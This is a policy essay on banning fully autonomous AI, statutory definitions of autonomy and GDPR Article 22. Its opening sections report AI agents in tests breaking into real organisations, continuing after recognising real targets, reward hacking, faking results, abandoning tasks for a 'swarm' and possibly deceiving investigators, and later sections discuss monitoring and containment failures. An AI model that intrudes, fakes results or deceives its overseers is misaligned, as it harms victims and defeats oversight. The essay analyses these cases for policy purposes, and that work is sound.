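After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the internet open. Nobody was monitoring the runs in a way that would have caught the intrusions as they happened. The earliest dated from April, Anthropic found them in late July, and the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

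One of the three models stopped by itself after it identified its target as real. Another identified the systems it had reached as a real company's and continued. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the model that stopped was the newest, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. No human stopped any of the six runs, which matters more for an argument about oversight.

These cases were not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents at four major developers acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results. This is a count, not a rate, so it can't show how often agents misbehave or whether more autonomous agents misbehave more often.

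### Would a ban have covered these cases?

A ban on deploying fully autonomous systems would not have covered any of the three incidents, because each happened while a developer was testing its models, either before release or outside the product that customers use.

Whether a ban on developing such systems would have applied depends on how it defined full autonomy. Under the working definition, all three qualify, since no human approved the agents' actions and, as it turned out, nobody could be relied on to intervene. OpenAI could have replied that it had engineers on call and an alert system, which looks like a human on the loop. That defence would have been reasonable on 26 June but weak by 28 June, because staff had by then seen an alert and let the test continue.

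Under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, a system is fully autonomous if it can write and run code beyond set constraints. OpenAI and Anthropic both set constraints, but OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs and Anthropic's got out through a gap that someone had left. A developer could therefore believe it was obeying the law until its agent got out.

A ban on AI that develops its own objectives, based on Adewumi's paper, would fit even worse. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. OpenAI, however, found that some agents had abandoned their tasks to serve what they called the "swarm", so a prosecutor might have had a case. But the breach began as an attempt to pass a test that humans had set.

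Extending a ban to testing also has a drawback. Developers turn off some safeguards in tests to measure what the underlying model can do, and Anthropic points out that this has to happen before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Exempting tests from the ban would avoid this problem, but would have exempted every incident described here. Containment and monitoring failed in each case, and a law could regulate those directly.

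The Sanders–Casar bill might have covered the July agents because it would pause the training of models above a computing threshold, however closely humans supervised them. This is an argument for pausing powerful models rather than for banning autonomy.

### Three more arguments for a ban

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) contains twelve arguments, but several apply equally to AI that humans supervise. A biased recruitment system is still biased when a manager signs each rejection. The paper also cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's count of AI incidents, which rose sharply after February 2023, but that count is based on news reports about all kinds of AI. The argument about blind trust even weakens the case for human supervision. If people accept what an AI tells them without checking, as Adewumi and colleagues fear,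 putting a person in charge of approvals will not help much.

The warning about "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, has held up better. OpenAI gave reward hacking as the explanation for the July breach a year later.

**Nobody may be answerable.** If no human chose an act, it may be unclear whom to punish or sue. Mitchell and colleagues raise this worry about autonomous weapons, and it applies to other agents too. One objection is that courts can assign an act to somebody who did not choose it. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a US appeals court's ruling in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under the federal computer-crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems.

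That works when the agent does what its user asked. But nobody asked the agent to break into Medicare, and computer-crime laws commonly require intent. In October, the Australian government was still considering whether the agent's actions had broken any law. A legislature could close this gap by making developers or deployers pay for any harm their agents cause, regardless of intent. The argument therefore supports strict liability at least as well as a ban, except where the harm is so large that no company could pay for it.

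**Safeguards are unproven.** Adewumi and colleagues review the protections that developers already use, including tests of one OpenAI model by more than 100 outside experts, and conclude that these are welcome but guarantee nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic would reply that the safeguards on their public products work and were not in place during the incidents. OpenAI later found that its production setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running.

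Those are a company's own figures, obtained after the event, about an attack it had already studied in detail. They are promising, but they do not show that the same monitoring would catch a different kind of attack. OpenAI's monitoring also relies heavily on a model's written reasoning, which, according to Adewumi and colleagues, sometimes leaves out what influenced the model's answer. And a safeguard helps only if staff turn it on and act on its alerts.

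If the problem is a lack of proof that these systems are safe, though, the natural remedy is a moratorium that ends when there is proof. Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit because they think some of their arguments will always hold. Their case for a permanent ban has to rest on those arguments, such as the loss of human agency, and not on the state of safety engineering.

**Commercial pressure erodes weaker rules.** Sanders' office argues that AI companies promised to pause if their technology became unsafe and then kept racing. That is too harsh a description of the summer, when OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests. But those pauses were voluntary, and each company decided for itself when to end them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a need to "guard against race-to-the-bottom dynamics"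 and calls for a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry.

Shopping agents show how quickly voluntary restraint can fade. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases autonomously, because they feared an agent might drain a bank account. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules that would let consumers tell an agent to buy things without confirmation.

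Lobbyists can weaken a ban too, by narrowing its definitions or adding exemptions. Supporters can answer that a clear prohibition is harder to weaken than a duty to take "adequate" precautions, because everyone can see when a company violates it. That is true only if the law draws a clear line between banned and permitted systems, and the line for autonomy is usually unclear.

### Some work is too fast, too remote or too plentiful to approve

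Adewumi and colleagues dispute the view that humans are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up progress. They argue that people who no longer contribute lose their sense of worth and some of their autonomy. That may be right, but it doesn't address work that humans cannot supervise step by step. A radio signal can take more than twenty minutes to reach Mars, so a person on Earth can't approve each turn of a rover's wheels. In commerce, PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) quotes the publication's own earlier claim that agents already transact "at speeds no human oversight loop can match". This is a trade publication's assertion, not a measurement, although software is clearly faster than a person at processing transactions.

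The volume of material makes human review difficult even when there is no hurry. Spending ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would take one reviewer about thirteen years of full-time work. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators of the July breach relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in it, and judged that reading the material by hand in the time they had was "completely infeasible". They also found the model unreliable at the task and could not rule out that it had deceived them.

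AI agents could benefit consumers as well as companies. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) that independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid the manipulative designs of large platforms. She discusses a draft bill that would make agents owe their users a duty of loyalty, which is a way to get those benefits without a ban.

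A supporter of a ban can reply that a human can stay in control without approving every step. A person can approve a route for the rover, or a budget and a list of suppliers for the invoice agent, and require the agent to stop at those limits. This is a good answer for many tasks, but a supporter who gives it accepts that agents may act alone within the limits. The dispute is then about how wide the limits should be.

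Safety software is the hardest case for a ban to handle. After its incidents, Anthropic built a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. For the most severe alerts, it currently expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but agents can take many actions in that time. A ban that required human approval before any automated action took effect would outlaw these protections along with the dangerous systems, so its drafters would need to exempt systems that can only stop activity.

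### Human intervention can make results worse

Some people argue that strong AI could offset human mistakes and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this idea to the film-maker Alex Garland, among others. They grant that software does not get hungry or moody, but add that language models are inconsistent in their own way.

The incidents provide some evidence for this side. Anthropic had automated monitors to detect flawed training exercises, such as those that reward a model for cheating. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use too long. At OpenAI, an automatic stop on 27 June would have done better than the staff who decided to let the test continue.

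In both cases, people wrongly overruled a warning. In the 1980 missile alarm, the warning was wrong and people were right to doubt it. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some computing time, while launching a missile by mistake might start a nuclear war. This suggests letting machines halt an activity without permission but requiring human approval for anything drastic. A carefully drafted ban could allow for this distinction, but not one that treats every automated decision alike.

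### Other countries may not follow

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that unnamed critics warn that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 similarly rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says that preventing the development of superintelligence abroad could be one of the biggest challenges for the Sanders–Casar bill. To address this, the sponsors propose using export controls, which the United States can impose alone, and seeking international agreements, which need other countries' consent.

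The objection that a ban would put a country at a disadvantage is stronger against a ban on capability than against one on autonomy. A country that stops training powerful models may fall behind in science and defence. If it instead requires a clerk to approve large payments, it loses some speed but keeps the model and can quickly change the rule. Losing speed would do more harm in fields where speed decides the outcome, such as defending a computer network against attack.

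A national ban also does less to protect people from AI systems run by foreign companies. The agent that opened the Medicare files belonged to an American company, which was running a test for its own purposes. An Australian ban would have been hard to apply to that test, so an American ban would have protected Australians better.

### Does existing law already cover the harms?

Opponents of a ban argue that it would only burden agents that do no harm, because breaking into computers, fraud and negligence that injures people are already illegal. The European Commission takes a version of this view on shopping agents. According to William Fry, the Commission assumes in its proposal that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer, and that consumer law continues to apply. But the Commission also proposes some new rules for agents. For example, consumers would have to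 confirm any purchase that the agent's provider earns a commission for suggesting, whatever level of autonomy they had chosen.

American officials are also using existing powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. But officials mostly use such powers after the damage is done. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research non-profit, complains that a corner shop needs more paperwork to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI needs to run thousands of agents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia says in the same article that he cannot be sure the July breach was unprecedented, because companies choose whether to report such incidents.

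Subramanyam's point is the stronger objection to relying on existing law. Victims cannot sue and prosecutors cannot investigate if they don't know about a break-in. Neither the Australian government nor the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything until the developer told them. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would welcome mandatory reporting, which would fill much of this gap without banning any system. A ban would need the same reports, because an authority could not have punished these break-ins without learning of them.

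## How could a statute define full autonomy?

Legislators who want to ban full autonomy would have to write their own definition. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal texts on AI agents, finds no widely accepted and binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Legislators could base a definition on what humans do, a level on a published scale, whether the system sets its own goals, how powerful its model is, what actions it takes, or whether anyone has authority over it.

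Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) warn in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, that a few words in a definition can substantially change a law's reach, and that drafters often copy definitions from laws with very different purposes.

### Five systems for a test

One way to compare definitions is to apply each of them to the same systems:

- A thermostat turns on the boiler when the room is colder than the householder wants.
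- A spam filter, which learned from emails that people had labelled, moves suspect messages to a junk folder.
- A trading algorithm buys and sells shares in fractions of a second, using a small model that learned from past prices. Traders can switch it off but can't stop a single order.
- A coding agent, built on one of the largest models, works overnight on a fault in a company's software with every approval prompt turned off. It writes code, runs it and installs it on the live system.
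- The invoice agent, in a new setting, pays every invoice it is confident about and asks the clerk only when it is unsure.

The working definition of full autonomy is fine for discussion but too broad to copy into a ban. It covers even a thermostat, since no human approves what the thermostat does or stands ready to stop it.

A good definition would exclude the thermostat and the spam filter, because nobody wants to ban them. It would cover the coding agent, which is the kind of system that worries supporters of a ban. It would also cover the invoice agent, because that agent decides when to consult a human. Whether it should cover the trading algorithm is debatable. The algorithm acts faster than anyone can intervene, but financial firms have used such programs for decades under separate rules, so either answer is acceptable here.

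### No human intervention after activation

> A system is fully autonomous if it carries out its task without human intervention after a person has activated it.

This is close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, similarly describes its highest level of autonomy as one where humans can only decide whether to use the system and perhaps set it up, for instance by giving a driverless car an address.

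The wording covers the trading algorithm and the coding agent, but also the thermostat and the spam filter. It actually describes automation. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard from ISO/IEC, uses "automated" for any system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that fire alarms and airbags have long worked this way.

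The same wording does not cover the invoice agent, because the clerk sometimes intervenes, and one question a month would be enough to keep the agent legal.

A drafter could borrow from the US defence act of 2018, which Cavello and colleagues reprint. One of its five alternative definitions of AI covers a system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". This would exclude a thermostat, because its circumstances hardly vary, but could cover a spam filter, because spammers keep changing their messages. Lawyers could argue for years over whether oversight consisting of one question a month is "significant".

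The European Union's machinery regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all the essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. The bidt entry objects that a machine would stop being "autonomous" as soon as one of those functions failed. A ban that used this wording would exempt machines with failed safety functions, which are the most dangerous ones.

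### A level on a scale

> An AI system is fully autonomous if its user can only observe it and switch it off.

This is the highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale. A drafter could get different results with another scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, finds that researchers grade autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role or by the user's role.

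The ban does not cover the thermostat if "AI system" excludes devices that follow a fixed rule. The spam filter is a borderline case, since its user can restore a message and correct the filter, but only after the filter has acted. The ban covers the trading algorithm and the coding agent, but not the invoice agent, because a clerk who answers the invoice agent's questions does more than observe.

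*Mind The Gap* warns about this effect. If regulators define agentic AI as Level 4 or 5, they create a safe harbour for Level 3 agents, which already use tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which adapts the car industry's levels to company software, puts an agent much like ours at Level 3. Such an agent carries out acts of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision and refers anything outside its domain to a human. It reaches Level 4 when its owner also trusts it with highly critical acts, so the size of an invoice could change the invoice agent's level.

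A system's level can also change with how it is being used. ISO applies its driving levels to whichever feature is engaged, not to the car as a whole. The coding agent is at the top of the scale at night and lower down in the morning, when a developer turns the prompts back on. A statute would therefore have to ban running a system at the top level, because a ban on selling any system that can reach that level would cover nearly every coding agent.

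The statute also should not simply refer to a scale that a private body maintains. Chesterman notes that the SAE had updated its 2014 report on levels of driving automation twice by 2018. If a criminal law followed each new edition, engineers could change the scope of a crime without a legislative vote.

### The power to change its own goals

> A system is fully autonomous if it can change its own goal, or the purpose people intended for it, without a human controlling or overseeing the change.

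A statute could follow the international ISO/IEC standard, which calls a system autonomous if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and does so "without external intervention, control or oversight".

Other institutions define autonomy in nearly the opposite way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an unmanned system's autonomy as its ability to achieve the goals its operators assign, and the German engineering academy acatech also refers to a predetermined goal. bidt notes the contradiction. A survey drone that plans its own route to a target its operator chose is autonomous under NIST's definition but not under ISO/IEC's. BSI (2024), the British standards body, describes autonomy in the aviation sector as a scale of human oversight and control, and its definition doesn't mention goals.

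On a narrow reading, the goal definition covers none of the five test systems, including the two it should cover. The coding agent still pursues the developer's goal of repairing the software, and the invoice agent still pays suppliers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls a system that modifies its own goals "the domain of science fiction". It was written in April, before some of OpenAI's agents abandoned their tasks for the "swarm" in July. Still, a ban based on this reading would apply to very few systems today.

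A broader reading can cover too many systems. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) says a thermostat is not autonomous because an explicit controller serves a fixed set of goals, and it counts choosing among possible goals as part of autonomy. The coding agent makes choices all night, such as whether to repair the old function or replace it, and whether to write a test first. The definition covers almost every agent if all of these count as choices of goals, and almost no agents if none of them do, so a statute would have to specify how large a change of plan amounts to a new goal.

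### A capability or compute threshold

> An AI system is fully autonomous if its developer used at least 10^25 computing operations to train its underlying model.

A statute could use training compute as a stand-in for autonomy. Compute doesn't measure autonomy directly, but developers know how much they used to train a model. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts from a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which the secretary of a new department would adjust every year, according to The Standard. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above the same threshold.

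The thermostat, the spam filter and the trading algorithm all fall far below the threshold. The coding agent is above it, and would be even if a developer approved every line. The invoice agent's status depends on which model the company bought. A company that used a smaller model would be within the law even if it gave the agent access to the whole bank account.

A test of capability has the same weakness. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats autonomy as a capability and ranks it on six levels, the highest being a system that modifies or copies itself. An agent's level on such a scale depends on what it could do, even if its owner never lets it do so.

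### A list of actions

> Nobody may let an AI system do any of the following unless a human has approved that particular act: pay out more than €10,000, dismiss an employee, or change the software of a live payment system.

This definition bans a list of acts when they are done without approval, rather than describing an autonomous system. The thermostat and the spam filter are legal. The invoice agent breaks the law if it pays €12,000 without approval, but not if it pays €900. The coding agent breaks it only if the software it repairs handles payments. Deleting a hospital's appointment records is not on the list, so the law would not cover it. The trading algorithm is legal unless legislators add share trading to the list.

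Lists of this kind remain usable as AI's capabilities change. Cavello and colleagues trace a family of American definitions to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that covered automated decisions by their effect on people. These definitions needed no update when ChatGPT appeared, while drafters had to revise those based on what AI can do.

A list can also reflect people's different reasons for objecting to autonomy. Chesterman separates three problems: managing the risk of driverless cars, the morality of letting weapons kill, and the legitimacy of public decisions made by algorithm. A single threshold of autonomy would have to serve all three, while a list can treat each separately, as the European rule on solely automated decisions does for the third.

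### Nobody with authority to revoke the mandate

> A system is fully autonomous if no identifiable human has the authority to decide what it may do and to withdraw that permission.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. It doesn't matter where the agent's goals came from. An agent with an owner can still be autonomous, because Ferreira separates the authority to direct an agent from the owner's power to shut it down.

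Each of the five test systems has someone with this authority, so the definition covers none of them. Ferreira classifies a coding agent that works for a developer as delegated rather than autonomous. His example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. A ban that used his terms would outlaw that harmless game-playing program but permit the coding agent on the live system.

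The definition might still be useful for agents that nobody answers for, such as one that keeps running on a rented server after its owner has disappeared. But an inspector would have to prove that no mandate exists anywhere. In a 2025 paper cited by *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh observe that the infrastructure for identifying and registering AI agents is missing. They describe making agents accountable either by tying each one to a legally responsible human or by giving it legal personality and assets to pay its debts. If a legislature created a register, it could ban unregistered agents, and that rule would be much easier to apply than the definition.

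### The results side by side

| Definition | Thermostat | Spam filter | Trading algorithm (disputed) | Coding agent without approvals | Agent that asks when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention after activation | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Top level of a scale | Left alone | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Changes its own goals (narrow reading) | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Missed | Missed |
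| 10^25 operations in training | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Caught, but also with approvals on | Depends on the model |
| Listed actions | Left alone | Left alone | Depends on the list | Depends on the software it changes | Caught for large payments |
| No revocable mandate | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Missed | Missed |

The agent that asks for approval when unsure is the hardest to cover, and many companies will have one because it is a sensible product design. Only the list reliably covers the payments the agent makes without approval, because a list applies to each act separately. The other definitions have to classify the system as a whole.

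Drafters can combine definitions. For example, a ban could apply only when an AI system takes a listed action and no human approved it or was in a position to stop it in time. This definition handles the five systems fairly well, but it introduces two difficult phrases, "AI system" and "in a position to stop it".

### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act already defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Autonomy in this definition helps determine whether the Act applies to a piece of software, but not whether that software is legal.

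The European Commission adopted guidelines on the definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*. The text dated 29 July, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires little autonomy. It describes a range from systems in which a human performs every function by hand to those that can run with no human involvement, "i.e. fully autonomously". The autonomy requirement excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A program that needs a person to type in every input still meets the requirement if it produces the output by itself.

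The guidelines give the spam filter as an example of an AI system because it learns from labelled emails. A simple thermostat presumably is not one, since the guidelines exclude software that only follows rules written by humans. The trading algorithm is probably an AI system if it learned complex patterns from past prices, but it is not one if it follows fixed rules that a trader wrote. Nobody supervises its orders in either case, so the classification depends on inference, another requirement in Article 3(1), and not on how much a human is involved.

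This broad definition does little harm in the AI Act because meeting it triggers few legal duties. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* (Egleston and Twiggs, 2024) gives spam filters as an example of AI that the Act leaves unregulated. Heavier duties depend on what people use a system for, and the bans in Article 5 cover practices such as social scoring, whether or not a human approves each score. If a legislature copied the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" into a ban on AI systems, the ban would cover spam filters too.

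The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* calls the definition opaque and says the guidelines "muddy the waters further".

The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, since the Act regulates systems by what they do, and a definition tied to one design would soon need updating. They read the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as covering everything from an agent that asks for approval before each action to one that never asks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) agrees that most agents count as AI systems, but notes that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" ones. A provider cannot avoid that classification with a disclaimer in its terms of service if its own materials show that a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable.

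For agents, then, the field of work matters more than the degree of autonomy. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices is not, unless it assesses someone's creditworthiness. They also find that the Act comes close to excluding one kind of autonomy without defining full autonomy, because a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

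### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what is allowed, as in "no AI system may pay out more than €10,000 without a human's approval". A standard states the aim and leaves a regulator or court to decide how it applies, as in "no AI system may operate without effective human control".

A company can build the rule into its invoice agent in an afternoon, but it can also evade the rule by telling the agent to split larger payments into amounts of €9,999. A judge applying the standard would recognize this as evasion, but an honest company couldn't be sure whether one clerk for 2,000 payments a day amounts to effective control until a court ruled on it.

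The European guidelines lean towards the standard. They reject mechanical application and exhaustive lists, and require assessing each system on its own characteristics. Egleston and Twiggs describe the Act as a balance between legal certainty and the flexibility to cover unforeseen technology.

That balance has become harder to strike in the United States. Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright*. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to set a figure, as the Sanders–Casar bill does for its computing threshold, so Cavello and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that Congress now has to get definitions right in the text. But if Congress wrote only "fully autonomous", the courts would decide what it meant, one case at a time.

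### Why criminal penalties demand more precision

A clear definition matters more when the penalty is prison than when it is a corrective order. People have to be able to find out beforehand whether an act is a crime, and a vague offence lets prosecutors pick whom to charge. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that ordinary people cannot understand, and European human rights law also requires clearly defined offences. Courts often resolve doubts in the defendant's favour, so a vague ban may cover much less than its sponsors intended.

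The Sanders–Casar bill would impose prison terms of up to 20 years on certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate it recklessly, according to Tom's Guide. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which protects an engineer who had no reason to suspect a violation. But this requirement doesn't fix a vague definition, because a prosecutor must establish what counts as a superintelligence before proving that someone ignored the risk of building one. The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is a much clearer standard, because a developer can count operations before and during training.

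"Paid €12,000 without approval" can support a criminal charge, but the vaguer "operated without effective human control" probably shouldn't the first time it is applied to a company. A legislature could instead have a regulator notify the company that its system lacks effective control and order it to stop, and make only disobeying that order a crime. Every company could then violate the standard once without committing a crime, which is tolerable for unapproved payments but not for an agent that could do irreversible damage on its first night of operation.

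### Two ways around the definition

A company could get around some definitions by adding a nominal approver. Suppose the law bans payments that no human has approved, and a company whose agent makes 2,000 payments a day hires a clerk to press "approve". In an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each payment, which is too little time to open the invoice. The agent works as before, but it now complies with a ban based on the listed-actions definition and drops below the top of the scale. A company could get around the mandate definition even more cheaply by naming one employee as the person in authority over ten thousand agents.

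Chesterman similarly writes that the safety driver in a test car satisfies the "legal fiction" that the car has a driver, even though people rarely stay alert when they have nothing to do.

A drafter could define approval as a decision by someone with the authority, information and time to refuse, but that would replace a rule with a standard, which is more open to interpretation. A more precise statute could cap the number of approvals per hour and require the invoice to be on screen, but the company could meet both requirements even if the clerk paid no attention to the invoices.

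A company can also divide one autonomous job into several supervised ones. For example, one agent updates suppliers' bank details, and a records clerk approves each change. A second agent matches invoices to orders, and a purchasing clerk approves the matches. A third sends the money, and the treasurer approves the day's total. If a fraudster submits new bank details for a real supplier, the records clerk sees a properly completed form, the purchasing clerk sees a genuine order, and the treasurer sees an ordinary total. All three approve their steps without anyone deciding to pay that supplier at that account.

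The law cannot simply forbid such splitting, because accountants divide tasks between people to prevent fraud. It could instead treat agents that serve one purpose for one company as a single system and require somebody to review the combined result. Similarly, American banking law makes it an offence for customers to break up cash deposits to avoid triggering a report. MeriTalk reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would also penalise attempts to circumvent its bans. These provisions depend on intent, so an authority would need evidence, such as internal emails, of why the company arranged its agents as it did.

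### What could an inspector measure?

Some supporters of AI bans argue that a ban will work only if it names measurable precursors of the danger. A ban on "AI that could cause human extinction" would apply too late, since nobody can prove the effect before it happens. They point out that nuclear agreements use concrete quantities. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and export controls on missiles are strictest for those that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. An AI ban could likewise apply to systems with specific abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers or acquiring money and computing power.

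The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Those figures mostly trigger inspections and export controls, and the underlying bans are broader. Plutonium is also a physical substance that someone has to make and store. A company can make an agent autonomous by changing one line in a settings file, and can change it back before an inspector arrives.

An inspector could still measure some aspects of autonomy. One method is to read an agent's permissions and list every action it may take without human approval. This is simple and precise, but fails if the agent can exceed its permissions, as an OpenAI agent did in July. The inspector could also use activity logs to measure how many actions the agent takes between human decisions, how long people spend on each approval and how often they refuse. A clerk who approves 2,000 payments a day and has never refused one is probably a nominal approver. But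 a company that knew what refusal rate inspectors expected could tell the clerk to refuse one payment in fifty to meet it.

The time it takes to stop a system is harder to fake. An inspector could order a halt without warning and time how long the agent keeps acting. If a payment becomes final after ten seconds and the halt takes four minutes, no human can intervene in time, regardless of the company's procedures. This measure comes closer to the working sense of full autonomy than any count of approvals. The test would have to begin with a fault that the staff don't know about, because OpenAI's staff were able to stop their agents in July but did not realise in time that they needed to.

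## How has the European ban on solely automated decisions worked?

Since 1995, the European Union has restricted important decisions about people that a computer makes alone. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Courts applying it have had to decide how much a human must do for a decision not to count as solely automated, and a ban on fully autonomous AI would raise the same question.

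### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule therefore doesn't cover automated processing that produces no decision, decisions that aren't solely automated, or decisions with lesser effects.

Article 22 applies only to decisions about individuals. An agent that breaks into a server isn't making such a decision, so the article offers little protection against incidents like the Hugging Face breach. It doesn't protect companies either. It wouldn't apply if the invoice agent refused to pay a limited company, but it might if the agent refused to pay a freelance translator. Nannini and colleagues list the EU laws that common kinds of agent trigger, and they name Article 22 for agents that screen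 job applicants but not for those that process invoices.

The decision also has to rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains "automated" as "without human intervention". In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's national regulators wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They thus rejected a literal reading, under which a company could escape the rule by having a clerk press a key. The guidelines do not bind courts.

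Finally, the effect on the person has to be serious. Cancelling someone's contract or stopping a benefit changes their legal position. Refusing a loan usually does not, since nobody has a right to one, but the effect can still be serious if it prevents a family from buying a home. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious effect. Choosing which advertisement to show someone would rarely qualify.

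The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

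These exceptions make Article 22 much weaker than a categorical ban. A bank may let software refuse loans without supervision, as long as every applicant has validly consented and staff will reconsider a refusal on request. That system is fully autonomous under the working definition, because each refusal takes effect before any human sees it.

### A right or a prohibition?

Article 22 is worded as a right, which people normally have to exercise, for example by asking to see their file. On that reading, a bank could automate its decisions until somebody objected, and few people object to a process they do not know about. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the bank must qualify for one of the exceptions before its software makes the first decision.

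The ambiguity dates from Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to "grant the right to every person" not to be subject to such decisions. A French law of 1978 had already barred officials and companies from judging people's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile alone. Article 15 was narrower than today's rule and covered only processing meant to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work or creditworthiness. Each country writes its own law to implement a directive, and countries interpreted Article 15 differently. Belgium prohibited such decisions, while Britain let people send a company a written notice demanding that it not decide about them by computer alone.

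The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so it must have the same meaning in all of them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions support this reading, because a company would hardly need a customer's explicit consent if it could automate freely until the customer complained. A practitioner's overview, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects the prohibition with human dignity and says its purpose is to protect people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision".

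### When a credit score is a decision

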